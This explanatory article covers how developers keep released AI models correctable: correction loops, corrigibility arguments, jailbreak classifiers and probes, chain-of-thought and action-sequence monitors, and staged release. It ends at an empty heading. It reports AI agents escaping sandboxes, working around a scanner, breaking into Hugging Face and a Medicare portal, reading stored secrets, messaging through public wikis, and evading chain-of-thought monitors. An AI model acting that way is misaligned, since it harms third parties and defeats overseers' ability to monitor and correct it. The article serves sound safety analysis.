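# Deployment controls that keep AI systems correctable after release

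## Correcting a model after release, and the pressures against it

Deployment controls are measures that let the developer of an AI model correct it after public release. They include monitoring, staged release, different access for different groups of users, rollback to an earlier version, limits on retraining, and safeguards that resist removal. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful behaviour, whether trained into the model or placed around it. To fix a released model, the developer has to notice the fault, reach every copy in use, and replace or restrict those copies. Each control helps preserve the developer's ability to do at least one of these things.

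How hard it is to correct a model after release depends mostly on where its weights are. The weights are the learned numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who has the weight files and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. With a hosted model, the files stay on servers that the developer or its contracted partners control. Users send requests over a network, through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can therefore replace a hosted model for every user overnight. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so its developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

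Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Developers fine-tune models to repair faults, but fine-tuning can also introduce new ones. Customers fine-tune general models to make them better at the customers' own work, sometimes on the developer's servers without receiving a copy of the weights.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons to plan for correcting a model after release even when developers have tested it beforehand. First, tests miss problems because the methods are young, the range of uses is enormous, some harms take years to develop, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it infers that it is being tested. Second, released models become more capable as users connect them to tools, find better prompts,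 or wrap them in software that lets them work through a task on their own. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, without changing the model itself. Agent software that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now runs without a break, and somebody soon uses it to destabilise a small country's government.

### The correction loop

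The correction loop is the repeated cycle of noticing a fault in a released model, deciding on a response, applying it and checking that it worked. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, adapted from a computer-security guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Before anything goes wrong, the developer works out how the model could cause severe harm, sets thresholds for action, and writes down who decides what. In the paper's example, the threshold is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, moving everyone else back to the previous generation until it has a fix. Customers need to know about this in advance, so the paper recommends writing the right to restrict service into contracts and having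 fallback systems for anyone who cannot tolerate an outage.

Preparation also means settling how much a machine may decide. A filter against pathogen designs must act automatically because the text would reach the user before a human could review it. Other decisions need human judgement, and for those the authors point to the Andon cord, a Toyota device that let any production worker stop the line.

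The developer monitors the deployed model by continuing to test it, scanning its inputs and outputs, and collecting reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and harmless activity such as an authorised security test.

Execution begins once an alert turns out to be real and serious. The developer informs the relevant authorities and industry partners, then contains the damage and removes the cause. To contain the damage, the developer might disable the account of the person designing the pathogen. If that person has already shared the design, containment of that incident has failed, although restricting other users may still prevent the next one. To remove the cause, the developer might train the model further so that it no longer produces such designs, but this takes time and can cause other problems.

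During follow-up, the developer tests the repair, preferably with outsiders, and decides whether to restore service. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically, and in some cases they expect the model never to return to service. Staff also investigate why the original threat analysis missed the problem and use the findings to prepare for future incidents.

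Another of their hypothetical cases goes through the whole loop in one night. A user asks a model with internet access to develop a universal antiviral. That copy of the model needs more computing power, so it hijacks requests that other customers are sending to other copies. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of answers are unrelated to the question, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. When the share of answers marked unsatisfactory reaches a 3% limit, the system automatically suspends service for all but a few essential users. Staff study the remaining traffic and conclude by five o'clock that there has been a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without them.

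In that story, only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who could mark it. If the limit counts marked answers as a share of all answers, it trips only when roughly 30% of all answers are already wrong, so the threshold is looser than it looks. The shutdown came quickly only because someone had decided beforehand that a team leader could order it.

The proposed framework draws on industries where such procedures have a long record, but the authors report no trial of it at an AI company. They expected leading developers to have parts of the toolkit already, but knew of no evidence that those parts would be enough in a catastrophe.

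### Five kinds of correction

The tools themselves run from blocking one person to switching everything off. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

1. Restrictions on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps an approved list and cuts off everyone who is not on it.
2. Limits on frequency: caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of end users, or on the number of applications that run on the model.
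3. Restrictions on capabilities or features: filtering outputs, shortening the text that the model can take into account at once, resetting long sessions, withdrawing the option to fine-tune, limiting autonomous action, or trying to train a dangerous ability away.
4. Restrictions on use: banning high-stakes applications, offering narrower versions of the model, or cutting its access to tools such as a web browser.
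5. Shutdown: taking the model off the market, cutting the power, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until an independent review approves.

A developer can combine these tools, for example by letting outside auditors fine-tune the full model while ordinary users get a version without that option. Some of the tools are weaker than they sound, though. The authors concede that the standard method of training on human ratings steers a model away from dangerous outputs but leaves the underlying ability in place. Blocking a user requires knowing who the user is, which is difficult when the person reaches the model through another company's product. Still, the milder tools were in ordinary use by 2023. By then, OpenAI had blocked access from Italy and from individual internet addresses, and had taken a tool for detecting AI-written text offline because it was inaccurate.

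Everything on the list requires the developer, or a partner acting for it, to control users' access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore leave open-weight models out of their framework. In a middle case, a business partner or cloud company holds a copy of a model that the public can reach only as a hosted service. The developer may have no direct control over that copy and has to rely on the partner, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend terms that require partners to carry out the developer's corrections.

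### Corrigibility and the basin argument

In most of this, the model is passive, like a recalled car. But researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have long worried that a system might itself resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that a system cannot achieve its goal once it has been shut down, so pursuing the goal gives it an incentive to ignore, avoid or sabotage a shutdown request. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts, and does not work against, its overseers' attempts to correct, change or stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* defines corrigible goals as goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. The restriction to designated channels matters because letting anyone change a system would not make it safer.

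Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly. His corrigible system respects an off-switch, but it also helps its overseers find out whether they built the right thing, keeps them informed, helps them fix mistakes, and leaves them in control of their resources. He bases an argument for optimism on this broader definition.

According to this argument, an AI system that builds or improves other systems will generally prefer successors that share its preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of what its overseers want, the distortion persists and may grow. A corrigible system instead prefers successors that share the overseers' preferences. It may have only a rough idea of what those are, but that is enough to know that the overseers would like it to understand those preferences more accurately. The system therefore works to reduce its own error, so systems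 that start with many different flaws end up roughly alike.

Christiano calls this region a basin of attraction, like a bowl where a marble rolls to the bottom from wherever it lands. If the basin exists, an imperfect first attempt is good enough as long as it lands inside. He admits that this is a simplification, that some small changes to a mind would still be disastrous, and that learned corrigibility can fail in the same ways as other learned behaviour.

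Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues that corrigibility should be an AI system's only goal. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wrote the piece independently, rejects Christiano's view that corrigibility will emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He argues that corrigibility, unlike almost any other useful goal, gives a system no reason to protect that goal from change. A nearly corrigible system should therefore help its developers make it more corrigible, and repeated modification would make it fully corrigible.

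Harms also describes an opposing tendency, in which learning to be competent may itself teach a system to resist interference, and he does not know which would be stronger. He has since added a notice that the basin metaphor has a critical flaw and that his attempt to formalize corrigibility mathematically failed. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that repeated testing and repair removes only the faults people can detect. The basin is best treated as a conjecture with a plausible mechanism, since nobody has shown that it holds for a powerful system.

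### Willingness and reach

If the conjecture is true, it would keep a released model correctable only with some help, because the argument makes two assumptions that may not hold after release.

Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a basin of attraction considers a system and its overseers, and assumes that nobody else is trying to change the system. He says that the aim includes "trying to avoid problems that could kick out of that basin". Once a model is in use, some of those problems come from other people. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can change it as they choose, and today's training methods do not require its agreement. A corrigible disposition may even make things worse if the wrong person gives the orders. Harms calls corrigible AI extremely vulnerable to misuse, and insists that a superintelligent system must be corrigible only to wise representatives.

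It also assumes that the makers still have access to the system. In Harms's version they do the modifying, so the pull towards the bottom of the basin comes partly from them. Much of that pull is lost when they no longer have access, so a copy of the weights on a stranger's hard disk will not move towards the bottom on its own.

Corrigibility, a model's willingness to be corrected, is easy to confuse with reach, the developer's practical power to correct every copy. The model that hijacked its neighbours' requests was hardly corrigible, but its developer could still stop it because the developer controlled the servers. A stolen copy of a perfectly corrigible model would accept correction, but its developer has no way to deliver any.

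The conditions affect each other. A capable enough system that was unwilling to accept correction could weaken the developer's reach by evading monitoring or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, by copying itself to outside machines, where the developer would probably have no control over it. A developer with reach can also keep training the system to accept correction. That seems a good reason to secure reach early, while systems are still too weak to resist. Monitoring, staged release, tiered access, rollback and limits on fine-tuning mainly support the developer's reach, and none of them makes a model more willing to accept correction.

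### Six outside pressures

An external pressure is any influence from outside the developer's training that changes a deployed model or hinders its correction. The six to consider are misuse, retraining by customers, users' attachment to the model, competition, government demands and theft.

Misuse is the hardest thing to monitor for, because misusers hide what they are doing. O'Brien and colleagues note that patient attackers spread their steps over time, so that no single step looks alarming and nobody connects them. Making the alarms more sensitive produces more false ones, and staff who see too many of those stop taking alarms seriously.

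Retraining by customers undermines the developer's preparation, because the customer is then running a model that the developer never tested and that may have abilities the original lacked. It can also undermine follow-up, because the developer can't be sure that a repair to the original works on the altered versions until someone tests them.

Users may be attached to a particular version of a model because they are fond of it or because they depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss only dependence, which they expect to worsen as more people use models for more sensitive work. They contrast this with two early models that were withdrawn quickly, before much had come to depend on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it produced fabricated information. If a model used inside hospitals or power companies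 were withdrawn, customers would press to have it back before the repair was ready.

Competition tempts developers to play down risks and release early, expecting to correct problems later. A developer that then corrects its model can lose customers to a less cautious rival. O'Brien and colleagues were unsure how strong this competitive pressure is. They found some companies that had delayed releases for safety testing and others that had rushed.

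Government demands can help or hinder correction. A regulator might force a withdrawal that the developer was avoiding or, as the authors briefly suggest, discourage a restriction on a model that too many people now need.

Theft is the most direct of the six pressures. A thief may copy the model's weights or use its answers to build an approximation of it. Either way, the developer can correct only the copies it still controls.

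| Pressure | Stage it threatens most | How |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Monitoring | Attackers disguise or spread out what they do |
| Customers' retraining | Preparation, follow-up | Tests and repairs apply to a different version |
| Users' attachment | Execution, follow-up | Withdrawal does harm or causes anger, and users press for an early return |
| Competition | Preparation, execution | Developers release early, and lose customers if they restrict |
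| Government demands | Execution | An authority blocks, forces or reshapes a correction |
| Theft | Execution | The developer has no access to the stolen copy |

A leak at one company can also make another company's model unsafe. In a third invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer has kept its hosted model safe for six months with careful filters. Then another company's most powerful model leaks. People use the leaked model to write inputs that get past the first company's filters, faster than its engineers can close the gaps, and the hosted model starts giving out instructions for an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but attackers using the leaked model could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone, even though its own weights never leaked.

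## Monitoring a model in use

The developer of a hosted model can look for faults in several places, both when the model answers questions and when it works as an agent, carrying out a task on its own with tools such as a web browser. Monitors that act earlier have less information. A filter that checks a response as the model writes it may still prevent harm, but it can't detect the whole pattern that an analyst could find in a month of records after the harm is done. People can evade any of these monitors, and so can some models, so developers run several together.

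| Monitor | What it covers | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Before or during an answer | Harmless requests refused, extra computing |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | During an answer | Harmless requests flagged, very little computing |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | The model's written reasoning | During a task or soon after | A second model to read the text, staff to handle alarms |
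| Action-sequence monitors | Everything an agent has done in a session | During a long task | Interrupted work |
| Log analysis | Stored records of many sessions | Days to months later | Storage, staff time, privacy |
| Outside reports | Effects on other people and their systems | After those effects appear | Harm already done, staff to check reports |

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller automated system that labels requests, outputs or actions as acceptable or not. Developers put classifiers around a model because its training to refuse is unreliable. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, so a novice could use it at every step of a long, dangerous process.

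*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built against universal jailbreaks. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds, and the developers fine-tune classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples. One classifier checks the request. Another rescores the answer after each new token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

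Anthropic tested two versions in different ways. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for one. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did.

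The second version covered chemical weapons and was meant to be practical. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. This refusal rate was tolerable, but the second version faced only automated tests. The reassuring result from human attackers came from the strict prototype.

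The human contest also exposed an error in the software surrounding the classifiers. The error allowed participants to receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### Probes inside the model

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system harder to defeat while using less compute. They first had one classifier judge each answer together with the request, since some answers look harmless without the question. This increased compute by half. To reduce it, they screened every exchange with a first stage that uses little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. The first stage can wrongly flag many exchanges because a flag only triggers the second check.

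In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. To produce each token, a model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. The probe computes a weighted sum of these activations to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. This adds little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. A single odd token can make the score jump, so they train the probe on an average over 16 tokens and use a running average once it is deployed. The probe's operator needs access to the activations as the model runs, which an ordinary API customer doesn't have.

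Probes also tend to make different mistakes from separate classifiers. Combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, although the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The final system weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In a month-long trial alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

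Human testers attacked each version in turn. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
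| Request and answer judged together | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. The cost column compares each system with the older classifiers, and if those needed about as much computing as the 2025 system, the newest would add less than 1% to what the guarded model needs. The fall in refusals is less impressive than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

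The security result is encouraging but is based on very few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, and testers found one, after about 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

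### The safety margin

Someone has to choose the score at which a classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that choice for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic wanted to sell the public the model's other abilities without its ability to find and exploit these flaws.

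Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws, which attackers and defenders both need to do. The classifiers also blocked some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers only gets answers to requests in this margin, which would do little damage. A jailbreak has to get much further to unlock anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release and accepted that the classifiers would block more legitimate work.

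The margin was tested within days, when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to a government order and a suspension of the model. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the margin worked as intended. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but others can repeat the comparison because it included models from other companies.

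Anthropic then trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Such caution can also hinder people defending against attacks. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record, the company's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters interfered.

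### Why most alarms are false

A wrong refusal leaves one user without an answer, while a wrong alarm sent to staff takes up their working time. Wrong alarms are very common when the events being monitored for are rare.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and one in a million, or 100 in total, is bad. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take over 8,300 hours a day, or more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts. If the developer automatically banned every flagged account, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent.

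A monitor that caught all 100 bad conversations would add only five true alarms and barely change the number of flagged conversations. Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.01% would cut that number to about 10,000. Adding a second check on the flagged conversations would help even more. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, staff would receive about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. Real monitors share many of their mistakes, because a conversation that one misclassifies will often be misclassified by the next. That is why it matters that probes and separate classifiers make mistakes on different conversations.

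### Monitors of the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually another language model, reads it for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around restrictions. Two agents may open the same file for different reasons, and their reasoning can reveal which one plans to misbehave before it goes further. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. It also reports that many researchers worry that changes in training methods or data, or larger training runs, could destroy this advantage.

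Monitorability is the extent to which a model's reasoning contains what a monitor would need to catch misbehaviour. Protecting it restricts how developers train, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI discovered that some of its automated graders had accidentally been reading chains of thought during training, and it published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* weighed the evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

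The worry became more concrete in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. According to Gizmodo, the model's system card, the safety document published with it, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The Stack reports that monitorability was significantly lower than in the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths.

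In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It said the evidence came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade the monitors. It also said that it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and that in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That lower rate is welcome, but monitors still have to catch the remaining violations, which have become harder to spot. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff quoted by The Stack, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was a core part of the company's strategy against misaligned models and had no good substitute.

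OpenAI is still investigating the cause. One suspected cause is a design called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this design and that part of the model's reasoning therefore never appears in ordinary language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues complained that such reporting caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the design. Outsiders can follow the trend because OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests, along with results for earlier models from o3 to GPT-5.4.

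### Monitors of whole action sequences

Approving one action at a time is not enough for agents that run for hours or days, because a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company learned this from a model built to work alone for very long periods, which it had released only for limited internal use.

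Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs. The new model often kept trying. In one test it was told to post results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the technique and later used it. On another occasion the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and openly said so in its reasoning.

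OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions through long sessions, and made those sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

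This completed the correction loop once, while few people depended on the model. The evidence that the repair worked is thin, though, because OpenAI gives no counts and the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The monitor also relies on an honest user. Alerting an employee is useful when their agent misbehaves, but if a customer deliberately misuses the model, the alert needs to go to the developer.

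### The Hugging Face intrusion

On the day OpenAI published that account, it discovered that its own agents had probably carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. The break-in is therefore weak evidence of how well those safeguards work, but it provides an unusually detailed record of how long a developer took to notice its own agents' activity.

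OpenAI's technical report shows that the signs began weeks earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a test called ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared server had crashed, another alarm led responders to find that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again.

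They got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion, finally led OpenAI to make the connection on 20 July.

Staff began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after that alarm. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. These included sensor credentials from the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

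OpenAI's sensors worked on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the company misjudged what the alarms meant, so more sensors would not have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how important the message board was.

OpenAI has since expanded chain-of-thought monitoring beyond internal coding work, where it had been concentrated, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. The new system should notify staff within 30 minutes, and severe alarms page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. If most alarms are false, the rule will take up a lot of staff time and may pause harmless work.

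OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company reached that conclusion after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

### Later analysis of logs

Stored records let a developer look for patterns across many sessions and accounts, and search them again when it has a better detector. Anthropic, for instance, analyses past use of its models for patterns of misuse. The harm may already have happened by then, but the developer can still warn the victims and repair the model.

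After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its records of earlier training and testing. It found that the models involved had learned to cheat and to probe their surroundings more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company prioritized cases for review by their type and the severity of their impact on third parties.

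Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs one of those cases from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, its security team had documented the incident following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

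OpenAI waited another 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in.

It took 54 days to search an enormous archive for something nobody knew was there, but the 29 days after that were mostly due to procedure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete, and that its review would now go back to November 2025.

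### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders notice problems that a developer's own monitors are not designed to detect. A classifier trained to detect weapons questions would have missed the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, but any user could see it. They also see damage to their own systems, as Hugging Face did several days before OpenAI realised it was involved.

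In early September 2026, four independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been communicating through wikis that anyone can edit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents were doing a web research test and exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks to help each other with it. Outsiders searched further and found more sites. Fortune (2026) mentions a chemistry wiki, built by a high-school teacher, on which agents made close to 30 edits between May and July.

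A developer may notice a fault long before the people affected hear about it. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

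Outside organisations can also fail to notice what a deployed model is doing. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

Someone at the developer has to sort the reports it receives. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It is also drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale might have shortened the argument between a government and a developer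 over how serious the jailbreak in the Amazon report was.

### The privacy cost of keeping logs

A developer can search only the records it has kept, and the records of a popular assistant contain details of people's illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work. The review that uncovered the Medicare break-in covered OpenAI's own tests and training runs, so it intruded little on customers' privacy. Searching customers' conversations as thoroughly would intrude more. In the example of 100 million conversations a day, staff would open about 100,000 innocent ones to find 95 bad ones.

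Developers can do some of the work without customers' data. Sharma and colleagues took their harmless training examples from contractors instead of real users. But to measure how often a classifier refuses ordinary requests, a developer has to run it on them, as Anthropic did with both generations of its system.

The usual ways of limiting what a developer keeps also make the records less useful. A developer that stores only flagged conversations loses the five bad ones that the monitor misses each day, which are the ones a later search is meant to find. Removing account names makes it harder to connect a patient attacker's steps. A rule to delete everything after 30 days would have erased the Medicare record on 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face and had reason to start looking.

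Keeping full logs for longer is also risky because they can leak. Fortune reports that agents sent so many requests to a Vanderbilt University web page that their queries, including one user's access key, ended up in a log that anyone could read.

A developer could reasonably keep records of its own tests for a long time, along with records of agents acting on other people's systems, since those agents can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. It could delete ordinary conversations much sooner and let staff read them only after more than one monitor has flagged them. Some slow, careful misuse would go undetected as a result. Better classifiers can make it easier to decide how much of that misuse to accept in exchange for privacy, but they cannot settle the question.

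## Staged release

Staged release means expanding a model's use in steps, with a check before each one, so that most faults are found while few people are exposed to them. This matters because a developer may take a week to notice a fault, and everyone using the model during that week could be exposed to it.

A hosted model usually goes first to the developer's own staff, then to outside testers, including government institutes and people paid to look for jailbreaks. The developer may then send a small share of ordinary traffic to the new model before switching everyone over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers the model's use inside the company and outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. Developers can merge or skip steps, but each skipped step removes a chance to stop the release.

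### What a gate needs

The check between two steps is called a gate. It needs a measure, a threshold and someone with the authority to stop the release. Suppose a developer wants to extend access to an agent from its staff to 1% of its customers. The measure might be the share of test tasks in which the agent does something it had no permission to do, and the threshold might be one task in a thousand. Staff should set the threshold before they see the results, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick one that the model passes. If nobody has the authority to stop the release, it could go ahead even after a failed test.

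Many companies have put parts of this in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Nine define capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting a deployment, but only eight do both. Seven of those eight also say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. Without that effort, a model can pass because the testers prompted it badly.

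Most of the thresholds are defined in words. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Because the policy is voluntary, the company that wants to sell the model also decides what counts as "meaningful help". OpenAI may not deploy a model at this level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier for an outsider to check but may measure the danger poorly.

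### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released the versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

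Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with researchers at several universities, who studied how convincing people found the text and how easily software could detect it. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but it did not consider the detector accurate enough to use alone.

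OpenAI had measures and the authority to stop, but it had not published a threshold at which it would halt the next step. In August, two young researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and from then on withholding the original protected people from very little.

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages, so it could pause between stages but could not undo one. The developer of a hosted model can return to an earlier stage, which makes a small trial much more useful.

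### How much use it takes to find a fault

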